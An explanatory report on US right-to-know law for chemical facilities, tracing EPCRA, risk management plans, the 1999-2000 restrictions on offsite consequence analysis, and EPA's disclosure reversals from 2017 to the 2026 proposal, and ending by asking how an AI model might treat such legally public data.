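# Should AI models withhold details of hazardous facilities that are legally public?

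## What does US law make public about hazardous facilities?

A hazardous facility is a site that holds enough of a toxic, flammable or explosive substance to injure people beyond its fence. Examples include chemical plants and refineries, but also some food warehouses, waterworks and farm suppliers. US federal law requires the owners of these sites to report what they keep there, and makes much of that information public. Congress wrote this principle, called community right-to-know, into law in 1986 so that people could learn what dangerous substances were near their homes and prepare for an accident. Some of the same details could help someone cause a release on purpose, so the government has restricted part of the record since 1999. Officials still disagree about which part to restrict.

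### Two accidents and a statute

In December 1984 methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA)*, the disaster led many members of Congress to support laws to protect against chemical accidents in the United States. In August 1985 a leak at another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, sent about 100 people to the hospital. In *25 Years of EPCRA*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers the law, traces it to both events.

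The leak at Institute, West Virginia, made it harder for Americans to believe, as they still could after Bhopal, that their own plants were safer. It also showed that neighbours who do not know which gas is in a tank cannot know whether to flee or to stay inside and shut the windows, and that fire crews without that information cannot know what to wear.

Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of October 1986. Under the Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know* (2017), each governor appoints a state commission, which appoints a local emergency planning committee (LEPC) for every district. An LEPC must include elected officials, police, firefighters, health and hospital staff, journalists, community groups and facility owners. It writes an emergency plan, which it reviews every year, with evacuation routes and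 a method for determining what area and how many people a release would affect. Residents can also ask the committee what a nearby plant is storing. The country has about 3,000 LEPCs, according to EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, a 2025 filing on how people use the system.

### Three reports from one factory

A hypothetical factory at the edge of a small town keeps 100,000 pounds of a toxic gas in one tank, uses the gas all year, and releases a little of it through a stack.

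Under the U.S. Code's *Emergency and hazardous chemical inventory forms*, the owner files a chemical inventory every March 1, usually as a Tier II report, with the local emergency planning committee (LEPC), the state commission and the local fire department. Any facility that must keep safety data sheets (the documents that explain a chemical's hazards to workers) has to file, although EPA may set quantities below which nobody has to. For each chemical, a Tier II report gives the name, the largest amount on site at any time in the past year, the average daily amount, how it is stored and where on the site it is kept. Both amounts are ranges, so the town would learn roughly how much gas the tank holds. A less detailed Tier I form, which groups chemicals by type of hazard, satisfies the federal statute unless somebody entitled to the Tier II details asks for them.

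A resident who wants to see the factory's Tier II report writes to the LEPC or the state commission and names the factory. The office has 45 days to respond. If the office has the report, it must make it available. If it does not, and the factory kept more than 10,000 pounds of the chemical, the office must get the information from the owner. The U.S. Code's *Public availability of plans, data sheets, forms, and followup notices* lets the public read these papers during normal working hours at a designated place, and requires the LEPC to announce this in local newspapers once a year.

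Gas released through the stack is reported separately to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a yearly national account of the toxic chemicals that industry releases or disposes of as waste, which covers over 600 chemicals, according to EPA's *What is EPCRA?*. Under the original law, a manufacturer with ten or more full-time employees had to file a form for each listed chemical if it used more than 10,000 pounds a year. The threshold for chemicals it made or processed was higher, and eventually settled at 25,000 pounds. The form gives the annual quantity entering the air, water and land, and how the plant treats its waste.

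Congress made the TRI a national collection from the start. In 1986 it told EPA to put the release forms into a computer database and to open the database, at cost, to any person "by computer telecommunication", which then meant by modem. A request for a Tier II report, by contrast, had to name one facility.

Neither filing covers what would happen to the town if the tank burst. Congress addressed this in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which require a risk management plan (RMP) from any facility that holds more than a set quantity of a listed dangerous substance. According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the plan summarises the facility's whole safety program: a hazard assessment with release scenarios, a history of past accidents, and measures for preventing and responding to a release. The rules require less prevention where the threat is lower, as for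 a process with no offsite accident in the past five years and no school, hospital or other public place within reach of its worst-case release. Facilities revise and refile their plans every five years, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*.

Congress meant the public to read these plans. The Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000) puts the number of facilities at over 15,000. In it, EPA reasons that rules alone will not guarantee safety, and that people who know about a local hazard can press the plant and their officials to reduce it.

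### The two-mile circle

Most of the argument has been about the plan's offsite consequence analysis (OCA), an estimate of how far a release could spread and how many people it could reach. For the imaginary factory, the engineers assume a worst-case release from the tank and calculate how far the gas would travel before it became too thin to threaten serious short-term harm. If that distance is 2 miles, the Code of Federal Regulations defines the vulnerable zone as a circle of that radius centred on the factory. (For a flammable substance, the radius is the reach of the fire or blast.) The circle covers about 12.5 square miles, so at 800 people per square mile it holds about 10,000 people.

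The 10,000 figure is the number of people who might lie in the path of some release. It is not a forecast of casualties from one, because a real cloud drifts with the wind and covers only a slice of the circle. The figure also doesn't reflect how likely a release is, so a well-run plant and a badly run one with the same tank can report the same circle. In 2000, the Department of Justice and EPA accepted that OCA results do not communicate risk by themselves, but argued that they become informative alongside other facts about a plant.

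A fire chief can use the 2-mile distance to plan an evacuation, but an attacker could also use it to compare plants. Because of that risk, Congress in 1999 and the two agencies in 2000 restricted public access to OCA results.

### Limits that were there from the start

Congress wrote several limits on disclosure into the original text of the 1986 Act, so not all of the limits stem from later security worries.

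The clearest limit is that, if the owner asks, the state commission and the LEPC must not tell the public where on the site a particular chemical is kept. The owner does not have to give a reason. Firefighters still get the location and may inspect the site. So a resident of the imaginary town could learn that the factory has the gas, and roughly how much, but not where on the site the tank is.

If the factory kept less than 10,000 pounds of some other chemical, and neither the LEPC nor the commission already had the Tier II information, the resident would have to state a "general need" for it. The office could then decide whether to ask the owner for it. This rule makes access depend on the resident's purpose, but it doesn't apply to reports already on file.

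The rules for trade secrets apply the same idea more strictly. An owner may replace a chemical's exact name with its general class after showing, among other things, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm and that rivals could not easily discover the name by reverse engineering. An official who knowingly leaks the name faces up to a year in prison. A doctor can still get the name by signing a statement of need and a confidentiality agreement. In a medical emergency, the treating doctor or nurse gets it immediately and completes any paperwork afterwards.

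The trade-secret rule is the only one with a stated harm, which is commercial. None of this is a counter-terrorism policy, but by 1986 Congress was already giving different people access to different amounts of detail, which is now usually called tiered access.

### What "public" can mean

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, any person may request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. The exemptions protect, among other things, classified information, trade secrets and personal privacy. The requester's identity and purpose normally do not matter, although purpose can affect the fee and the speed of the reply, and it can count when a release would invade somebody's privacy. Someone who lives beside the factory therefore has the same claim to a record as a stranger on another continent. This stops officials from favouring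 requesters they like, but it also means they cannot use FOIA to inform only the neighbours, because they must be ready to give everybody what they give one person. To get a different result for OCA information in 1999, Congress had to write an exemption. FOIA does not cover state and local bodies, so requests to an LEPC fall under the 1986 Act and state law.

When people call a fact about a facility "public," they may therefore mean any of several things. The word should not cover the condition in the last row of this table.

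| Condition | What a person has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Posted online | Search for it | Toxics Release Inventory data |
| Released on request | Write to an agency or committee and wait | A named factory's Tier II report; the parts of a risk management plan outside the OCA |
| Readable only in person | Go to an office, read and take notes | The OCA sections of a risk management plan |
| Restricted by law | Belong to a group that the law admits, usually under conditions | A trade-secret chemical name; EPA's electronic database of OCA results |

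Risk management plans fall under more than one of these rows. They are public by statute, according to EPA's *Accessing RMP Data*, but a FOIA request yields only the material outside the OCA. Members of the public can read the OCA in a federal reading room, where they may take notes but may not photocopy or remove anything, according to EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*. EPA-approved researchers can receive the OCA information with the facilities identified, but the U.S. Code prohibits them from passing it on or putting it on the internet.

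The condition also applies more to the document than to the fact in it, so there is no single answer to whether the fact is "public". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Access*, an LEPC member may tell a resident, aloud or in a letter, that the factory's zone reaches 2 miles. The member may also let the resident read the OCA pages that contain the figure, but not take away a copy.

### Who uses the information

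Emergency services are the least disputed users of Tier II reports. Fire departments receive them directly, and local emergency planning committees need them to decide whom to warn and which roads to keep open. In 2018 Congress also gave community water systems access to the reports for facilities in the area their drinking water comes from.

Use by residents is harder to gauge. EPA's headquarters reading room, the busiest in the country, received 36 visits from 2022 to 2024, and several state and local agencies that EPA had contacted for an earlier filing had recorded none. Having to visit a federal office, often by appointment, deters people. Yet EPA also assumes only about 322 inquiries a year to its online tool, which tells people whether an address may lie in a vulnerable zone and requires no trip. TRI data have had a much wider audience. The Department of Justice and EPA described extensive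 use by community and environmental groups, the news media, state and local governments and industry. Most residents who learn anything about a nearby plant probably learn it second-hand, from a newspaper, a campaign group or the fire chief, so visitor counts miss them.

In *Risk Data Is There Despite Efforts To Hide It* (2026), published in the magazine of the Society of Environmental Journalists, Davis argues that reporters have a stake in keeping the plans open because they use them to tell readers what a worst-case accident would do to the people near a plant. Davis gives the security argument little credit. Researchers also have a claim to the data, because the statute lists research among the purposes of the TRI forms.

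A resident, a reporter or an attacker can now put such questions to an AI model, which can search, read and combine large numbers of documents in minutes. Should the model share everything that is legally public, or withhold some details that a clerk would have shown to anyone who asked in person? And should it treat a question about one plant near the user's home differently from a request for a ranked list of every plant in the state?

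## How did the government decide what to keep off the internet in 2000?

At first, EPA planned to put everything online. In 1996 it announced a single electronic system for risk management plans, and it designed the form for a database, with check boxes, yes-or-no answers, numbers and one prose summary. An advisory committee from industry, government, universities and public interest groups helped with the design. Nearly all its members wanted the plans on the internet, according to EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure of Off-Site Consequence Analysis* (2000). EPA's experience also supported putting them online, because residents could already request paper inventories under the 1986 Act but rarely did.

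About 15,000 facilities filed plans, the first of which were due in June 1999. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and intelligence agencies objected before EPA could post the plans in full. EPA and the Department of Justice later said these agencies feared that anyone in the world could search the offsite consequence analyses for a facility to attack without leaving a record. The analyses fill four of a plan's nine sections. EPA kept those four off its website and posted the rest.

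EPA could keep the four sections off its own website, but recent amendments to FOIA seemed likely to force it to give electronic copies to anyone who asked, and only Congress could change that requirement. A requester could have posted the sections online the same day.

### The Act of August 1999

The change came in U.S. Congress' *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which President Clinton signed on August 5, 1999. (The "fuels" are products such as propane, which Congress largely freed from the program where a site burns them or sells them at retail.)

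Congress exempted the OCA results from FOIA for one year. In that year the President had to assess how much posting them online would raise the risk of terrorism and other crime, and how far public disclosure would encourage companies to prevent accidents. He then had to issue rules on distribution that minimised the risk of both crime and accidents. The exemption would continue if he issued the rules on time. Otherwise it would lapse, along with a ban on disclosure by officials, making the results easier to obtain.

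Congress also settled several points in advance:

- Any member of the public must be able to see paper copies for "a limited number" of facilities anywhere in the country, so the agencies could not confine people to plants near their homes.
- Officials and researchers who receive the data may not publish the OCA sections, EPA's database, or a statewide or national ranking of named facilities made from them. A willful violator faces a fine for each facility, up to $1 million a year, but no prison.
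- Owners may publish their own results. About 1,000 facilities had told EPA by August 2000 that they had done so.
- Most facilities had to hold a public meeting about their plans within 180 days and certify to the director of the FBI that they had held it. Small businesses could post a summary instead.

The ban covers the form of the data, not its content, so members of local emergency planning committees may still discuss the results. The EPA and the Justice Department traced this choice to Representative John Dingell, who explained that Congress was worried about a large database on the internet and did not want to stop officials from discussing individual plants with their communities.

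In January 2000, President Clinton assigned the question about crime to the Department of Justice and the question about accidents to the EPA. Both agencies reported in April.

### Justice's assessment

The Department of Justice based its *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) on a review of trends in terrorism. The department reasoned that terrorists increasingly wanted mass casualties and were taking more interest in weapons of mass destruction. Those weapons are hard to make or obtain, so causing a release at a chemical plant that already holds dangerous material might look easier. The department concluded that the risk of an attempt was "both real and credible", and that posting OCA data online would increase it by offering "one-stop shopping" for targets.

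Nobody had yet caused such a release in the United States. Justice cited two plots by domestic groups that law enforcement had foiled in the previous two years, and releases that military forces and terrorists had caused abroad. Some commenters called the American examples irrelevant because the criminals had personal knowledge of the facilities they targeted. EPA and Justice replied that the cases showed that criminals in the United States had considered using chemical releases to kill large numbers of people. That is a fair reply, but the internet question depends on whether published data would help somebody choose a target, and the agencies did not offer these cases as examples of that. To argue that the data would help, Justice relied on what the data contained and what an attacker would presumably want.

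The Justice Department ranked the contents by how useful they would be. It considered how far a release would reach, and which people and places were within that distance, the most sensitive because these details would let someone compare the possible harm at different sites. The chemical, the quantity and the release scenario came next. Safety features such as the dikes around a tank came last, partly because nearly identical details were already public elsewhere in the plans.

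The method of release mattered to the Justice Department as much as the content. The department considered internet posting the most dangerous method because it would combine wide distribution with anonymity. It considered paper copies that people could take home almost as dangerous, since anyone could scan them.

### EPA's assessment

EPA could not study the effect of OCA data directly, because the plans were less than a year old and the public had hardly seen the results. It reasoned by analogy, mostly from the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported emissions had fallen 43 percent since 1988 while industrial production had risen 28 percent. To find out whether publicity had contributed, EPA looked at seven companies that the press had repeatedly named among the country's worst polluters, and found that they had cut their emissions by 65 to 95 percent between 1990 and 1996.

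EPA called this comparison informal. One weakness is that the companies with the largest emissions also had the most to cut, so they might have improved faster than the rest even without bad press. When commenters criticised the focus on the worst polluters, the agencies answered that even facilities with fairly low emissions had cut them significantly more after bad press than facilities that had none.

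A second comparison uses data that are closer to accidents. In four states, sudden releases of hazardous substances from fixed sites fell by about 60 percent from their peak in 1992. Oil spills and transport accidents, about which companies had to disclose much less, showed no trend. They are a useful comparison group, but they differ from releases at fixed sites in more than disclosure rules, and measuring from a peak makes the decline look larger.

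EPA had only one case that involved OCA information itself. In 1999 a newspaper reported on a wastewater plant, using accident scenarios that the plant had chosen to include in its public summary. The mayor and the utility promised to fix the safety problems, and the utility decided to replace its chlorine a year and a half earlier than planned. This is how EPA expected disclosure to improve safety.

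The strongest evidence in the assessment is about how people get information. Local committees held reports from about 560,000 facilities and received about 3,500 requests a year for them, roughly one per committee. New Jersey had received fewer than 10 requests for facility reports under its own accident prevention program since 1988. Scorecard, a website run by the advocacy group Environmental Defense, was serving about 600,000 page views a month. Viewing a page takes far less effort than writing a request, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is enormous. Scorecard ranked each facility by county, state and nation and explained what its chemicals do to people. EPA concluded that the public uses hazard information when it is easy to reach and someone has already interpreted it. It also concluded that disclosing the OCA results would probably reduce the number and severity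 of accidents significantly.

The two assessments together make the problem harder, because the rankings that helped draw people to Scorecard were also what the Justice Department feared and Congress had forbidden officials to publish. A table that shows residents that their local plant is worse than its competitors shows an attacker the same thing. Editing the data could do little to separate the benefit from the danger, so the agencies had to decide who could see it, how much of it and under what conditions.

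### Deciding without numbers

EPA and the Justice Department proposed a rule on April 27, 2000, received 68 comments and held a hearing. Several commenters said the assessments were fundamentally flawed because neither quantified its claim. The agencies replied that they had little time and no clear basis for estimating the probability of an accident or an attack. They said nobody could measure the effect of data the public had not yet seen, the program was only a year old, and terrorism was changing. They added that they did not need statistics to decide how to distribute the data.

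This last reply is weaker than the others. The agencies could choose between paper and the internet without estimating how many lives would be saved or lost under each approach, but they could not know whether their choice would save lives. They acknowledged that they lacked the data for such an estimate.

The agencies judged that a deliberate release would do far more harm than a typical accident, because the attacker would be trying to do harm. They also expected the danger to begin as soon as the data went online, while public pressure on companies would take time to work.

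A rough calculation shows how much depends on these judgements. The accidents that facilities reported for the five years to mid-1999 killed 33 people, all of them on site, or about 6.6 a year. Suppose that posting the data would have prevented a fifth of those deaths, about 1.3 a year, and that a successful attack would have killed 1,000 people. Posting would then have caused more deaths than it prevented if it raised the yearly chance of such an attack by more than about 0.13 percentage points, or 1 in 760. Both assumptions are invented, and the calculation leaves out some 8,300 injuries and more than $1 billion in damage. Still, nothing the agencies cited could show whether the real increase was ten times above or below this threshold.

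One commenter objected that the agencies were neglecting well-documented accidents because of "greatly exaggerated fears of the unknown". The agencies answered that an attack was a risk even though none had happened yet, and that the trends made one more likely. Both positions were reasonable given what each side knew. A reader who thinks the chance of an attack was tiny, and that a website would barely change it, has reason to agree with the commenter.

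### Who may see what

The final rule came out on August 4, 2000, one day before the deadline. EPA has since changed other disclosure rules, but these tiers were still in force in August 2026. EPA's regulations set them out as follows.

| Route | What a person can see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's website | Selected OCA details, such as the weather assumed, the model used and the safety systems considered | None |
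| Address checker | Whether an address might lie in a vulnerable zone | None for people in the United States; available online, by phone or by mail |
| Federal reading room, any facility | The full OCA sections for up to 10 facilities per calendar month, anywhere in the country | Government photo identification, a signature and a certificate that the person is within the limit; notes but no copies |
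| Federal reading room, local facilities | The full OCA sections for every facility in the LEPC district where the person lives or works, and for any other whose zone reaches into it | Proof of home or workplace and a signature; notes but no copies |
| LEPC or other local agency that chooses to take part | The full OCA sections for the same local facilities | Notes but no copies; no federal requirement to check identity or count facilities |
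| State agency that chooses to take part | The full OCA sections for the facilities local to that person's home or workplace | Notes but no copies |
| Government officials | Electronic or paper OCA data for their own state, and for others on request | Only for preventing, planning for or responding to accidental releases |
| Qualified researchers | OCA data with facilities identified | No passing it on or posting it |

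There must be at least 50 federal reading rooms. By January 2021 some states had none. According to EPA, visitors to appointment-only rooms had to name the facilities several days ahead so that staff could have the pages printed and delivered.

The agencies based the monthly limit of 10 on a count of facilities by county. Of the counties with any facilities, 82 percent had no more than 10, so most residents could read about all of them in one visit. The agencies first proposed to count local facilities towards the 10 and to rely on local committees to inform people in crowded industrial districts. Commenters warned that many committees were inactive or had no money for this. The final rule therefore lets people read about their local facilities in addition to the 10, which they can use to compare a nearby plant with similar ones elsewhere. Other commenters wanted a limit of 10 a year. Even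 at 10 a month, one person can read about at most 120 facilities a year outside the local area, less than 1 percent of the total.

EPA and Department of Justice's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000), a fact sheet for the public, explains how to use these sources together. A resident of the imaginary town in the previous section would enter a home address in the checker and learn that it might be in a vulnerable zone. The checker would not name the factory, but it would list agencies that could. With the name, the resident could look up the factory's accident history and safety measures online, then read its OCA sections at a reading room or perhaps at the local committee.

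The checker cannot give a definite yes, because a facility may report its position from any point on a large site. Many commenters wanted it to name the facility too, arguing that a warning without a name would only alarm people. The agencies refused because users of the checker are anonymous. They originally called it a "risk indicator" but dropped that term after commenters pointed out that the checker doesn't measure how likely an accident is.

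The first row of the table is the least satisfying. Some commenters said that the details chosen for the website would be meaningless without the rest, and a resident would probably have little use for an assumed wind speed. The agencies thought that information on safety systems would help people question a plant's managers. But they would not even add the name of the chemical in the scenario, because someone might combine it with other details. Security officials call this concern the mosaic effect.

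### Replies to "it is already public"

Commenters argued that posting the OCA data would add little risk because much of it was already public. The agencies agreed that many facilities had described their worst case in the summaries EPA had put online, and that every facility covered by the meeting requirement had shared at least an outline with its neighbours. But EPA and Justice replied that some summaries gave all the OCA figures and others almost none, and that nobody could sort or compare them electronically. The meetings had happened once, and companies had presented their results in different ways. To get records held by local committees, a person had to contact somebody, and the agencies believed that criminals usually avoid such contact.

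The agencies asked how much posting information would add to what people could already find, which is now often called marginal risk. They applied this test consistently in at least one case. They would otherwise have considered the details of safety systems sensitive, but they posted them because nearly the same details were already online in other parts of the plans. The agencies accepted the argument that information was already public when the existing version was about as detailed and as easy to get as the new one, but not when it was patchy or took work to obtain.

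Other commenters pointed out that people could calculate similar results from public sources. The agencies answered that this would take "significant effort and know-how", and that nobody had put a comprehensive collection online. They conceded that some organisations had published databases of worst-case scenarios, but said these were less accurate.

EPA's own assessment casts doubt on this reply. EPA had found that the general public was unlikely to do the calculations but that motivated and skilled people could do them "with relative ease". Someone planning a mass killing is motivated, and may be skilled or able to recruit someone who is. If so, withholding the results would stop a curious resident more reliably than a determined attacker. Justice's best answer is that not every attacker is determined or skilled, and that a ready-made list might attract people who would never have done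 the calculations themselves. That is plausible, but neither agency had evidence on how many attackers belong to each group. The reply also holds only as long as few people have the know-how and are willing to make the effort.

Another objection was that the data were not a "roadmap" for an attack, because they left out much of what an attacker would need. The agencies replied that they had never claimed the data were a roadmap, and that information could raise the risk even if it supplied only some of the important pieces.

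### What made the collection dangerous

Five properties of the database recur in the agencies' reasoning, though the agencies never listed them together. The database would have covered all 15,000 facilities, and people could have searched it, compared facilities on the same measures, and used it anonymously. Its figures came from the companies and carried official authority. The agencies let an official state a single fact about one plant in a letter because such a fact has few of these properties.

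The tiers match the properties fairly well. No route gives an anonymous member of the public full details in bulk. People can use the website and the address checker anonymously for the whole country, but they learn little about any one facility. In the reading rooms, people who show identification can read detailed paper records on a few facilities. The rules for state and local agencies follow the same logic. A local committee does not have to check anyone's identity, because most committees have information on only a few facilities. A state agency has information on many more, so it may show people only the records for facilities near where they live or work.

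Some commenters called the lack of identity checks at local committees a loophole. The agencies decided that anonymous access to a small collection posed little risk, and that the extra work of checking identities might discourage committees from offering access at all.

The ban on ranking facilities is a poorer fit, because it depends on where the numbers came from and not on what a reader could do with the rankings. It applies only to officials and researchers, and only to rankings made from OCA data. The agencies confirmed that a state official could rank facilities using similar or even identical figures from another source.

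Congress did not restrict what private citizens may publish. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Proposed EPA Rule Would Assist Terrorists* (2000) warned that activist groups would probably put the information online themselves. Logomasini complained in *Internet, EPA and Terrorism?* that Congress should have banned anyone from posting it, and that the final rule might "well ensure" that somebody did. The agencies had thought that handwritten notes would take too long to turn into a large database and that readers would trust them less than a government document. So the system relies on a large collection being slow to build and unreliable, rather than illegal.

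One commenter noted that baseball schedules and stadium seating capacities are on the internet, even though they would help a terrorist estimate how many people an attack on a stadium might kill, and asked why OCA data should be treated differently. EPA and Justice replied that OCA data also show the size of the affected area and the kinds of buildings in it, not just the number of people, and that a chemical plant, unlike a stadium, could itself become a weapon of mass destruction.

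The second answer is much better. The first describes a difference in detail that a few more web pages about stadiums could remove. The second changes the argument, because a list of stadiums can have all five properties (complete, searchable, comparable, official and open to anonymous users), and hardly anyone thinks the government should hide it. So the five properties cannot justify a restriction by themselves. They matter when the facts concern something that could cause exceptional harm, and when an attacker could learn something from the collection that is not obvious, such as which of 15,000 facilities has the most neighbours in its vulnerable zone. Everybody already knows that a stadium is full on match day.

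### Did the rule defeat its own purpose?

The sharpest criticism came from people who accepted EPA's findings. EPA had concluded in its benefits assessment that the public uses information when it is easy to get. Yet the agencies made the most useful part available on paper in federal buildings during office hours. Several commenters called this "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a rule without a rational basis, and said the agencies had essentially disregarded the assessment.

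The agencies replied that they had to address both assessments together and could not satisfy each finding separately. They also argued that the data would be used more than the chemical inventories were. A website would tell people that the data existed and where to find them, there would be more places to read them, and people could understand an OCA result without further calculation. The agencies expected about 20,000 people a year to use the address checker and 5,000 of them to look for more information.

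The critics were closer to right on the facts. EPA now assumes only a few hundred inquiries a year to the checker, and its reading rooms have few visitors. EPA's evidence from 2000 already suggested that use would be low, since people had rarely asked for paper records. The low use means that the agencies overestimated how much of the benefit they had kept, but it does not prove that the rule was wrong, because they had accepted some loss of benefit in return for security.

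Before the rule existed, EPA had also found that many state and local officials were so worried about the Act's penalties that they would not request OCA data or discuss the results, although the law allowed them to do both. The agencies tried to correct this by stating in the rule exactly what officials could share and reminding them that only willful violations were criminal. Some commenters thought the rule would instead make officials more afraid, because it confirmed that the information was dangerous.

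Other commenters argued that if the public could not easily see the hazards and press companies to reduce them, the government should require companies to act, by guarding their sites, storing smaller amounts of dangerous chemicals or switching to safer ones where feasible. This would have lowered the danger from both accidents and attacks. The agencies answered that Congress had told them to regulate the distribution of information, and that they had no time to take up the wider question of how to reduce the hazards.

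## Why has the EPA kept changing its disclosure rules since 2017?

The 1999 Act restricted only the offsite consequence analysis. The rest of a risk management plan was on EPA's website in 2000, but the agency later restricted that too. People who wanted to read it had to visit a federal reading room, ask a state or local official who had the plans, or file a FOIA request. EPA acknowledged in 2022 that the Act did not require this added restriction.

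Since 2017, the EPA has moved twice to open this part of the plan to the public and twice to close it, and the White House changed parties before each reversal.

### A right to ask the company

On January 13, 2017, a week before President Obama left office, the EPA issued a rule that let anyone ask a facility for information about its chemical hazards. The owner had to reply within 45 days. Owners also had to tell the public what information they could request and how, through open means such as a website or social media. They had to hold a public meeting within 90 days of a reportable accident.

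EPA reasoned that communities need this information to protect residents and first responders. It cited two studies of local chemical inventories, which indicated that disclosure makes property prices better reflect the hazard and helps communities direct resources to emergency planning. Property prices are an odd measure for a safety rule, because they show that people act on the information but not that fewer people get hurt.

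Most of the 2017 rule never took effect, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule*. In December 2019, under President Trump, EPA rescinded the right to request plant details but kept the public meetings. It argued that the earlier rule had "underweighted security concerns" relative to the benefits for accident prevention, and cited the Justice Department's 2000 assessment as evidence that criminals can use assembled public data to pick targets. It added that the 2017 rule would let people get a plant's details anonymously and in one place, which might reveal more about the plant's weaknesses than scattered records would.

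The 2000 assessment supports this less well than EPA suggested. The Justice Department was writing about OCA results, which the 2017 rule did not release, and its main fear was a national database for comparing thousands of plants. Under the 2017 rule, a person had to know that a plant existed and approach its owner. They would then have received several facts about that plant, which would be more useful to an attacker who had already chosen it than to one still looking for a target. EPA did have a point about anonymity, because some companies would probably have posted the facts online to avoid answering requests.

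### Six miles, and a website for everyone

In March 2024, under President Biden, EPA restored the right to ask, but only for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a facility. It chose six miles because 90 percent of the worst-case distances for toxic chemicals are six miles or less. The imaginary factory's vulnerable zone has a radius of 2 miles, so the right would cover an area nine times as large, with about 90,000 people at the same population density. Where a zone extends beyond six miles, some of the people inside it could not ask.

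The 2024 rule also required owners to provide the information in several languages, disclose certain safety recommendations they had declined to follow, and keep a record of requests for five years. The radius and the record dealt with much of the worry about anonymity. Some industry groups still called the radius unjustified, and others called the whole duty redundant because people could already ask a local emergency planning committee under the 1986 Act. EPA answered security concerns by citing studies that had found no sign that disclosure contributed to attacks.

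In the same month, EPA opened a website, the RMP Public Data Tool, that anyone in the world could use without these limits. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters (2025), an alliance of unions and health, justice and environmental groups, dates the launch to March 1, 2024. For each facility, the tool showed the address, parent company, type of industry, chemicals, accident history and emergency contacts, in a list or on a map. It contained no OCA results, and the coalition's list of its contents doesn't include chemical quantities.

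Under these two decisions, a stranger had no right to ask the factory's owner which chemicals were on site, but could read their names on EPA's website. Part of the reason for this inconsistency is probably legal. Under FOIA, an agency must post a record electronically once people have requested it three times and are likely to request it again, and EPA had acknowledged in 2022 that it might be violating this requirement by withholding the data. FOIA binds federal agencies but not companies, so EPA was free to limit what owners had to tell strangers, but had much less freedom to limit what it published itself.

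The tool had some of the features that had worried the government in 2000. It was national, searchable and official, and people could use it anonymously to compare plants. But it left out the distances and populations that had worried the Justice Department most. Someone could have used it to find every plant that held a particular chemical, but not to rank those plants by the number of people in danger.

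### Thirteen months online

On January 30, 2025, ten days after President Trump returned to office, the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, and 15 other trade groups wrote to the new EPA administrator, Lee Zeldin. Their *ACC RMP Coalition Letter to Lee Zeldin* asked EPA to begin a new rulemaking and to "immediately shut down and remove" the tool. The groups objected that anyone with an internet connection could now see thousands of documents on chemical inventories and safety procedures. They pointed out that more than 90 percent of the chemicals in the program are also on a Department of Homeland Security list of substances that criminals might misuse. This overlap shows that the chemicals are dangerous, but not how much the tool helped a would-be attacker.

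On March 12 EPA announced that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule. Zeldin said that the previous administration had ignored national security experts and had made facilities "more vulnerable to attack". In April the tool disappeared from EPA's website.

The order of events suggests that the letter had some influence, but EPA says in *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* that the tool is offline while the agency evaluates it and makes "enhancements". The tool had been open for about 13 months when EPA took it down. Its removal stopped new searches but did not affect any copies people had already made.

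The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters asked EPA on April 24, 2025 to restore the tool. It argued that the data save lives in an emergency, cost companies nothing extra because they already file the plans, and give plants a reason to be good neighbours. It also argued that the data cannot be security-sensitive, because Congress and EPA had decided that they should be public. This last argument is weak, because data can carry some risk without carrying enough to justify a law, and Congress was concentrating on the OCA results when it decided in 1999 that these data did not need a special restriction.

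The coalition makes a stronger argument when it writes that the most durable security comes from having fewer dangerous targets, through safer plant designs and technologies. In 2000 the agencies could set this argument aside as outside their task. That reason does not apply to the 2026 proposal, which covers plant safety as well as information.

### What the 2026 proposal would show

EPA published its new proposal on February 24, 2026. Owners would no longer have to answer requests from the public. EPA would bring back the online tool and write its contents into the regulations, so that about 11,500 facilities would appear on the same terms. For each of them the tool would show:

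- the names of the regulated substances;
- a safety data sheet for each substance;
- the facility's accident history;
- emergency response information, including whether the facility has its own response role, how it would notify people of a release, and the name and telephone number of the LEPC;
- scheduled emergency exercises.

EPA would remove the map and let people search only by county or facility name. EPA's *Fact Sheet* presents the result as "limited" information that should meet both emergency needs and security concerns. EPA does not explain in any detail how the map or a wider search would help an attacker, so the middle column of this table is partly inference.

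| Limit | What it might prevent | What it costs a resident |
|---|---|---|
| No map | Seeing at a glance where plants cluster or stand close to homes | No quick way to tell which plants are near |
| Search only by county or facility name | Sorting the whole country by chemical, company or industry | No search around a home, school or workplace; plants across a county line are easy to miss |
| Five kinds of data | Building a fuller profile of a plant | Possible loss of other details the old tool gave, such as the parent company |
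| No requests to owners | Little, since most of the same facts would be online; the main aim is to save companies money | No right to an answer from the plant, to a translation, or to the list of declined safety recommendations |

EPA argues that a county search is enough for anyone within six miles of a plant, and that it would also reveal plants residents had never heard of. It would help people who don't know a plant's name, but a six-mile circle often crosses a county line, and some counties are so large that most of the plants listed would be nowhere near the person searching. Toxic gas can drift across county lines, so a resident who worries about it needs to know a plant's distance and direction, which a map shows.

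EPA would refer residents to the LEPC named in the tool for anything further. In a 2023 survey covering 49 states and two territories, states reported 2,554 active committees and 1,236, about a third of the total, that were inactive or whose status was unknown. In those districts, the tool might give a resident the telephone number of a committee that no longer meets. EPA cites the figure in support of the tool, which could fill the gap and show officials where committees need help. The tool could fill that gap for the five kinds of data, but it could not replace a person who knows the town's evacuation plan or can tell a caller how far the factory's zone reaches.

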